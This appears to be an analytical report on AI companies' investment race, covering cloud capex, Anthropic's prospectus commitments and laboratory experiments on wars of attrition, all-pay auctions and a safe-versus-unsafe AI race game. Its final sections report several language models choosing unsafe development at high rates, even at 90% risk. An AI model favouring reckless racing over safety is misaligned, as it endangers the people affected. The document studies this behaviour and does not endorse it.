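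Amazon's cloud business gives a better idea of whether the investment could pay off. Amazon (2026) reported that its cloud sales grew by 39.3% in the third quarter, to an annual rate of $184 billion. The business has an operating margin of about 39% and, at the third-quarter rate, invests about $204 billion a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would add about $177 billion to annual sales and, at the same margin, $68 billion to annual profit. That would be an annual return of about 17% on two years of investment. With 20% growth, the return would be under 8%.

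The higher return would explain the investment even without a race, but with the lower one, Amazon might reasonably ask whether it was building for its customers or to keep up with Microsoft.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) summarises the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026. At the end of 2025 the company was earning 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing power, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was earning about $2.08. Its own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, because other companies own most of the data centres it uses. Some of the capital spending that Anthropic relies on therefore appears in the accounts of Amazon and Microsoft.

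Anthropic has signed seven contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion, and it can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time.

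If Anthropic paid the fixed $441 billion in equal instalments until its contract with Microsoft ends in May 2033, it would owe about $68 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is equivalent to $67 billion a year, so even without further growth, revenue would roughly cover the payments but leave nothing for salaries. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale and should have about $200 billion after it, enough for about three years of payments without any revenue.

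A rival would therefore have to wait a long time to outlast Anthropic. In a war of attrition, a firm that knows it has less money than its opponent should leave at once. None of Anthropic's large competitors has left since the prospectus appeared, but some are richer than Anthropic, and the others may expect investors to fund them just as generously.

### Suppliers with a stake in their customers

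Some of the demand for data centres comes from developers that the data centres' owners have helped to finance. Microsoft, for example, has invested in OpenAI and rents computing power to it. By the end of June 2026, Microsoft's business customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of future revenue, 84% more than a year earlier. Excluding OpenAI, the increase was 25%. Little of Microsoft's present cloud revenue comes from frontier developers, but a good part of the growth in its contracted future revenue depends on whether OpenAI can pay.

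Microsoft also owns a stake in Anthropic, which has promised to buy at least $44.9 billion of computing power from Microsoft by May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. In the quarter to June, Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on the stake. The gain adds to reported profit but provides no cash for data centres unless Microsoft sells some of the stake.

Amazon also has both a stake in Anthropic and a cloud contract with it, on a larger scale. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and Amazon recorded $9.5 billion of gains on its Anthropic investments in the third quarter of 2025. Those gains made Amazon's net income appear to fall a year later, even though its operating income had reached $28.1 billion with a record margin. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon could lose money on the stake and the contract at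 the same time.

Anthropic's contract with its rival SpaceX is worth up to $45 billion by May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site InterCapital. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. SpaceX could therefore harm Anthropic by giving notice, but it would lose $15 billion a year in rent. A firm in a war of attrition would not normally sell its opponent the means to keep competing, so the contract suggests that SpaceX doesn't expect to win by driving Anthropic out, or that it needs the rent.

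### Too little or too much

Executives have said fairly consistently that they fear building too little more than too much. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's Pichai said that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk of moving too slowly was higher. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that a month later Microsoft's finance chief, Hood, told analysts, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." In October 2026 Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and told investors, "We can fund this plan."

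The reasoning can be sound even for a company with no competitors. Suppose that having too little capacity when demand is strong costs four times as much as having too much when demand is weak. The company should then build if it sees more than a 20% chance of strong demand. Competition raises the cost of a shortage, because disappointed customers go elsewhere and may not return. Both a firm in a contest and a monopolist with impatient customers would therefore make statements like Pichai's.

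Microsoft has been the most explicit about what would make it stop. When an analyst asked in July how the company would protect itself against overbuilding, Hood answered that "if the demand environment changes, you just slow down" purchases of chips. Chips and similar short-lived equipment make up about two thirds of Microsoft's capex, and the company can order them late. Nadella added that everyone was reading a book about 1873, the year a railway boom ended in a financial panic. The previous October, he had said that Microsoft would turn away business that depended too heavily on a few customers, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

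Hood named demand as the reason to slow down and didn't mention rivals. That explanation fits ordinary investment better than a war of attrition, though a finance chief would be unlikely to tell shareholders that the company was losing money to outlast Amazon.

Alphabet may find it harder to slow down. At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun. The total is more than five years of capex at the 2026 rate, although it also covers energy and inventory.

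Investors seem to tolerate heavy spending when sales keep up with it. Microsoft's shares rose 9% in July, when its cloud growth was strong and its capex steady (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth*, 2026), and they rose again in October. But Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in a day, two and a half times its capex for the year, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

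That fall can't be attributed to capex alone. Alphabet's search revenue had grown by 12% when analysts expected 15%, and investors feared that AI was taking its customers. Amazon had also missed forecasts for revenue and profit. A cleaner test would be how investors react when a company changes its spending plans on a day when it has no other news. Even if investors clearly punished spending, companies might not slow it, since Amazon and Alphabet both kept their spending forecasts for 2026 and promised more for 2027.

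### Who has stopped

A few firms have stopped in one sense or another, most of them young developers.

| Firm | What happened | Sense of stopping | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Microsoft hired most of its staff and licensed its models | Halted capability growth | An attractive sale, with far richer rivals ahead |
| Adept, June 2024 | Amazon hired several founders and licensed its technology | Halted capability growth | The burden of raising money, and a sale |
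| Character.AI, August 2024 | Google rehired its founders and licensed its models | Halted capability growth | The cost of training, and a sale |
| 01.AI, early 2025 | The Chinese developer gave up training the largest models and built on DeepSeek's | Halted capability growth | Cost and a rival's lead |
| Microsoft, spring 2025 | It slowed or paused some early data-centre projects | Cut investment, briefly | A change of plans |
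| xAI, 2026 | It merged with SpaceX | None, as it still trains models | Possibly a richer parent |

Most of these developers left the frontier race while they still had a business. That fits the prediction that a visibly weaker firm leaves a war of attrition early. But the first three also had a buyer, and a good offer makes leaving attractive even to a firm that might have won, so we can't tell from their exits which reason mattered more. Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, but it had left the frontier race two years earlier.

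The sales did not slow the race either. Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman then ran Microsoft's AI division, and by July 2026 Microsoft was offering its own family of models, including one for reasoning. Inflection's exit removed a competitor with limited funds and strengthened Microsoft, which can spend $170 billion a year.

Microsoft's pause in 2025 comes closest, of the cases on the list, to a large company voluntarily cutting investment. The pause didn't last, and by October of that year Hood was saying that the company was behind. A year later, demand still exceeded supply. Other companies may have concluded that whoever slows down first loses sales, which would make another voluntary cut less likely.

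No leading developer has permanently halted capability growth, and OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks. A lasting halt by Anthropic alone looks improbable, given its prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company keeps to Amodei's position there that limits on progress need coordination, and warns investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI development. Anthropic has sold $81 billion of shares on that basis and would have to explain a halt to its investors.

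### Telling the explanations apart

Spending would rise in a contest, in a war of attrition and in a market where customers simply want more computing power. The explanations give different predictions only when something goes wrong:

| Event | Contest | War of attrition | Growing demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four equal firms leaves | Each survivor spends more, but the total falls by about a ninth | Survivors stop fighting once the market can support them all | Survivors build what the departed firm would have built |
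| Chips stand idle, but the prize is as valuable as before | Spending hardly changes | Losses mount until a firm leaves | Spending falls |
| Finance becomes expensive | All the firms cut back | The firm with the least money leaves | Firms still build whatever pays at the higher rate |

The figure in the first row comes from the Tullock contest with a fixed prize. No exit so far has been large enough to test it.

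Microsoft's late deliveries in October 2026 were close to a natural experiment, because its spending fell for a reason unrelated to its rivals or its customers. In the four-firm contest, each rival should respond to a $5 billion cut by spending about $1.7 billion more, whereas in an arms race it should spend less. But either response would be hard to detect, because the cut was less than 1% of the four companies' capex and Alphabet's forecast alone has a range of $10 billion. The rivals also had hardly any time to respond, since Meta had already reported, Alphabet reported on the same day and Amazon reported the next day. A $50 billion delay that rivals had known about for several months would be a much better test.

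The best evidence at present is in the second row, and it suggests that demand is driving the spending. Hood reports that Microsoft sells any capacity it can free up almost immediately, and Jassy says of Amazon's new chips that "Customers are gobbling it up". As long as this demand continues, the cloud companies have a commercial reason to build and little need to exhaust each other.

Yet some of those customers are themselves racing. When Anthropic rents a data centre from Amazon to train a stronger model than OpenAI's, Amazon records a sale that looks like ordinary demand, even though it comes from a contest between developers. The cloud companies could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing how much of their new capacity serves paying users of existing models and how much trains new ones, including their own. Spending to serve users should continue through a joint pause in capability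 growth, but much of the spending on training would lose its purpose.

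## Do people and AI models play these games as theory predicts?

Market figures can't show which game the AI companies are in, partly because nobody outside a company knows its payoffs. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can compare what people do with the equilibrium. The theory assumes that players can find that equilibrium and ignore money they have already spent. Real people sometimes spend more than the theory predicts and sometimes less, and this seems to depend largely on when they have to pay.

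### Leaving a costly fight

In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) had 282 people in Mannheim compete in pairs for a prize of 100 points. Most of them played a war of attrition with a running clock. Each player paid a private, randomly drawn cost per second until one of the two pressed a button to leave. With costs between 2.2 and 4.4 points a second, a player whose cost is 3.3 should in theory be ready to stay for about 18 seconds, and one whose cost is 2.75 for 42 seconds, at a total cost of 114 points, more than the prize.

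People gave up sooner than theory predicts. The average fight should have lasted about 14 seconds, but fights played in real time were about 21% shorter. When players instead set their limit in advance and a computer worked out the result, the shortfall was about 11%. Play did not move closer to equilibrium over 24 rounds. Whether people faced the same opponent six times in a row or a new one each round made no difference, which is evidence against an unspoken agreement to quit early. Risk aversion is a more likely explanation, since in this model it makes players at every cost level plan to quit earlier.

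*War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010) tested Fudenberg and Tirole's model of exit on 190 participants at two American universities. Participants played as firms in pairs. Each firm received revenue of 100 points a second while both stayed in the market, and 400 if its rival left. Players knew their own costs but not their rival's, and each round had a 1% chance of ending every second. In the last ten of the 20 rounds, the firm with higher costs left first in 76% of pairs and the firm with lower costs in 18%. In the rest, the round ended before either firm left. When costs were far apart, the firm with higher costs almost always left first.

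The median difference between observed and predicted exit times was zero, even though participants weren't solving the differential equations behind the prediction. Participants also left sooner when there was a higher chance that their rival would be profitable even in a shared market and so would never leave. This chance was about 2% in half of the sessions and 14% in the others.

Half of the sessions presented costs as money the firm was losing and half as income it could have earned elsewhere, but exit times were about the same. A developer losing money and a cloud company passing up rent on its data centres might therefore behave alike. Neither experiment showed a general tendency to stay in too long, which would be expected if past losses influenced people's decisions.

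### Paying before the result is known

In all-pay auctions, people have spent far more than theory predicts. Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), in *All-pay auctions*, had 120 economics students bid for 100 points, worth about $1.35, in groups of four, eight or twelve. In equilibrium, the bids add up to 100 points on average, whatever the size of the group. The actual total exceeded the prize in 141 of 150 rounds. Total bids fell from about 250 points in the first round to 205 in the tenth in groups of four, and from 490 to 240 in groups of twelve. Only four students finished with a profit, and the largest profit was 19 points.

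Hardly anyone bid more than the prize. The winning bid was above 100 in only eight rounds, and the overspending came from several people bidding high at once. By the last round, about half of the students in groups of eight and two thirds in groups of twelve bid close to nothing. These shares almost exactly match the equilibrium. The students who stayed in did the overbidding, and they averaged three to five per group regardless of group size.

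*An Experimental Investigation of Overdissipation in the All Pay Auction* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and Tucker, 2008) calls such overbidding pervasive and notes that people often make bids that guarantee a loss. Overbidding may be less common with two bidders. Hörisch and Kirchkamp also ran two-player all-pay auctions, where revenue did not differ significantly from the prediction. Tullock contests show a similar tendency to overspend. Of the ten earlier experiments Hörisch and Kirchkamp list, seven found overspending and one found underspending.

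Theory predicts play less well in the dollar auction, in which the runner-up also pays. *Framing effects on bidding behavior in experimental first-price sealed-bid money auctions* cites a 2002 replication with results like Shubik's, in which both leading bidders paid well over a dollar. *Competitive Escalation and Interventions* reports a series of experiments with a simplified version, in which most people bid more than €10 for €10, and so did experienced managers. *The Dollar Auction Game* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2016) compared individuals with groups that decided together. Play rarely reached the equilibrium, but groups did better on average and people improved with practice.

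The contrast may arise because a player watching a clock sees the loss grow and can stop at any moment, while a sealed bidder commits the whole bid before learning anything. Hörisch and Kirchkamp found a smaller shortfall when players set limits in advance, which fits this explanation, but their estimates are too imprecise to establish the difference.

### A race between safe and unsafe development

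None of these games includes a danger that comes from winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds one. Two players each run a company. In every round, each chooses either safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves them forward 1.5 steps. Each player gets 1 point for the round if both choose safe and 2 points if both choose unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 points and the safe player gets 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 0.2 probability of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and the players split them if they tie.

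Unsafe play creates a risk only for the winner. If the maximum risk is 60% and the winner chose unsafe development in half of the rounds, it has a 30% chance of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The loser keeps its small earnings and faces no risk, no matter how often it chose unsafe development.

For players who choose one course and keep to it throughout, the formulas give these average payoffs:

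| Outcome for the player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe against a safe rival (T) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both safe (R) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both unsafe (P) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival (S) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Game | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

At a maximum risk between about 13% and 51%, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, but the experiment didn't test that range. Players have more options if they can react to each other's moves. Against a rival that always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins by half a step, and in a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, it adds only a 6.7% chance of a setback. Always playing safe is therefore never an equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han compared that strategy with always playing unsafe and with two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe.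 At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy. At 10% and 60%, players in equilibrium start unsafe and keep playing unsafe.

The participants came from Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for research. The main analysis covers 338 of them, whose average age was 28. They competed for a prize worth £2. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%.

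Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but people did not. The drop from 10% to 60% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers added the 10% group later and 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality and other traits, the drop could be due to chance.

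The opponent's previous move mattered much more. If it was unsafe, the odds that a participant would also make an unsafe move were more than twice as high. Participants' appetite for gambling, measured beforehand by their choices among lotteries, did not predict their play.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, players who were behind tended to be less safe, but this result is only just significant and disappears when the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. After a player's own unsafe move, the relation is reversed, and players who were behind tended to be safer. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

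### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of them chose unsafe development, to the nearest percentage point. It also gives the rates for the human players, excluding the first round, and for a simulation by Pham and colleagues in which successful strategies spread through a population.

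| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The other two were Claude Sonnet 5, which chose unsafe development in 22% of its first five rounds across all risk levels, and Claude Opus 5, which did so in 33%. Opus 5 played unsafe nearly every time at low risk and almost never at high risk, and its 33% average suggests that it also played safe at 60% risk. This is the best policy for a player who knows that its rival will make the same choice, because two players who both play unsafe earn slightly more than two who both play safe when the risk is 10%, and much less at the higher levels. These results don't show whether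 the model reasoned that way.

The Gemini models responded to risk but still raced more than half the time at 90% risk, where two players who always play unsafe earn 6.8 points each instead of 59. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at every risk level. But people mostly responded to their opponent's last move, while Pham and colleagues found no strong pattern in GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

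People also varied far more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group 340 human and 420 model records of the first five rounds by similarity of play. It found eleven patterns and left 13% of the records unsorted. People showed all eleven patterns, while every Opus 5 record fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe ones. Part of this difference is expected, because one model playing a copy of itself is more like one person playing many times than like many different people.

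Only two of the models, and no people, played versions with three to five companies. They chose unsafe development this often:

| Companies | GPT-5-nano at 10%, 60% and 90% risk | GPT-5.4-nano at 10%, 60% and 90% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.3%, 18.0%, 13.3% | 84.3%, 84.3%, 82.4% |
| 4 | 21.2%, 30.3%, 28.8% | 87.6%, 88.8%, 84.4% |
| 5 | 20.2%, 21.2%, 24.2% | 80.2%, 87.1%, 84.7% |

GPT-5.4-nano raced much more than it had against a single rival, but that doesn't show that extra competitors made it reckless, because the payoffs also change with the number of companies. With five, each company loses 0.2 points in a round when everyone plays safe and gains 0.8 when everyone plays unsafe. The instructions are also longer, and each figure comes from only ten races.

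The models may also not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, although five of the seven are also small, cheap versions of their makers' models.

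Evidence from other games suggests that models bid less than people. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, studied auctions in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. People tend to bid more than theory predicts in these auctions, whereas most of the models that departed from theory bid less. This difference may not carry over to the investment race, because the study used older models and only the winner pays in these auctions. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of games that both people and models have played, found no published comparison of the two in all-pay auctions or Tullock contests, the games closest to the investment race.

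### From the laboratory to the boardroom

A £2 prize is a poor stand-in for a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and students and online workers are not boards of directors. However, managers also escalated in the dollar auction, so business experience alone doesn't prevent escalation. Boards decide as groups, and group decisions helped in Morone and colleagues' experiment. But a company can't play the AI race ten times to learn from its mistakes, so the students' first-round bids may be a better guide to how companies behave than their last-round bids.

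The private risk in Fernández Domingos and Han's game is a larger obstacle, because a player can escape it by losing. At the maximum risk of 90%, playing safe against a rival who is always unsafe earns 5.4 points, not much less than the 6.8 from racing too. If a single setback instead wiped out both players' earnings, the safe player would expect only 0.54, while racing would still be worth 6.8. The risk would reduce both payoffs in the same proportion, so racing would be the better reply to a racing rival at any risk below 100%, much as in Tan's model. Playing safe together would remain just as attractive as before. Shared danger should therefore make people in this game more afraid of being the only safe player, unless they also care about the harm to others, which the experiment did not test.

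Overbidding is the departure from theory most likely to make a real race longer and more expensive. Cloud companies order data centres years ahead, as in an all-pay auction, and there are about as many large cloud companies as there were active bidders in the last rounds of Gneezy and Smorodinsky's experiment. If they behaved like the groups of four in the last round, they would together spend about $2 trillion on a $1 trillion prize. Having paid in advance, they would also save less by leaving. People's tendency to answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves would prolong a race too. Their indifference to a rise in the risk of disaster from 60% to 90% suggests that a worse forecast might not stop them.

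Early quitting has the opposite effect. If real firms quit earlier than equilibrium predicts, by as much as Hörisch and Kirchkamp's players did, the three-year war of attrition described earlier would last about 2.4 years and cost the two firms $470 billion instead of $600 billion. This applies more to a developer that loses money every month than to a company that has already paid for its buildings. When the maximum risk was 10%, people also played safe in more than a third of their moves, while the simulated population almost never did, so a real race might have more lulls than theory suggests. Copying can help too, because players are more likely to play safe after seeing a rival do so, although no rival followed OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

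If companies relied on AI models for strategic advice, their choices might become more alike. Boards consulting a model that played like Opus 5 could all stop at the same level of risk, which would help in a stag hunt, while boards consulting one of the Gemini models might all keep going. The instructions given to a model could matter more than which model a company chose. When Pham and colleagues told models how much risk their company's executive liked to take, switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.
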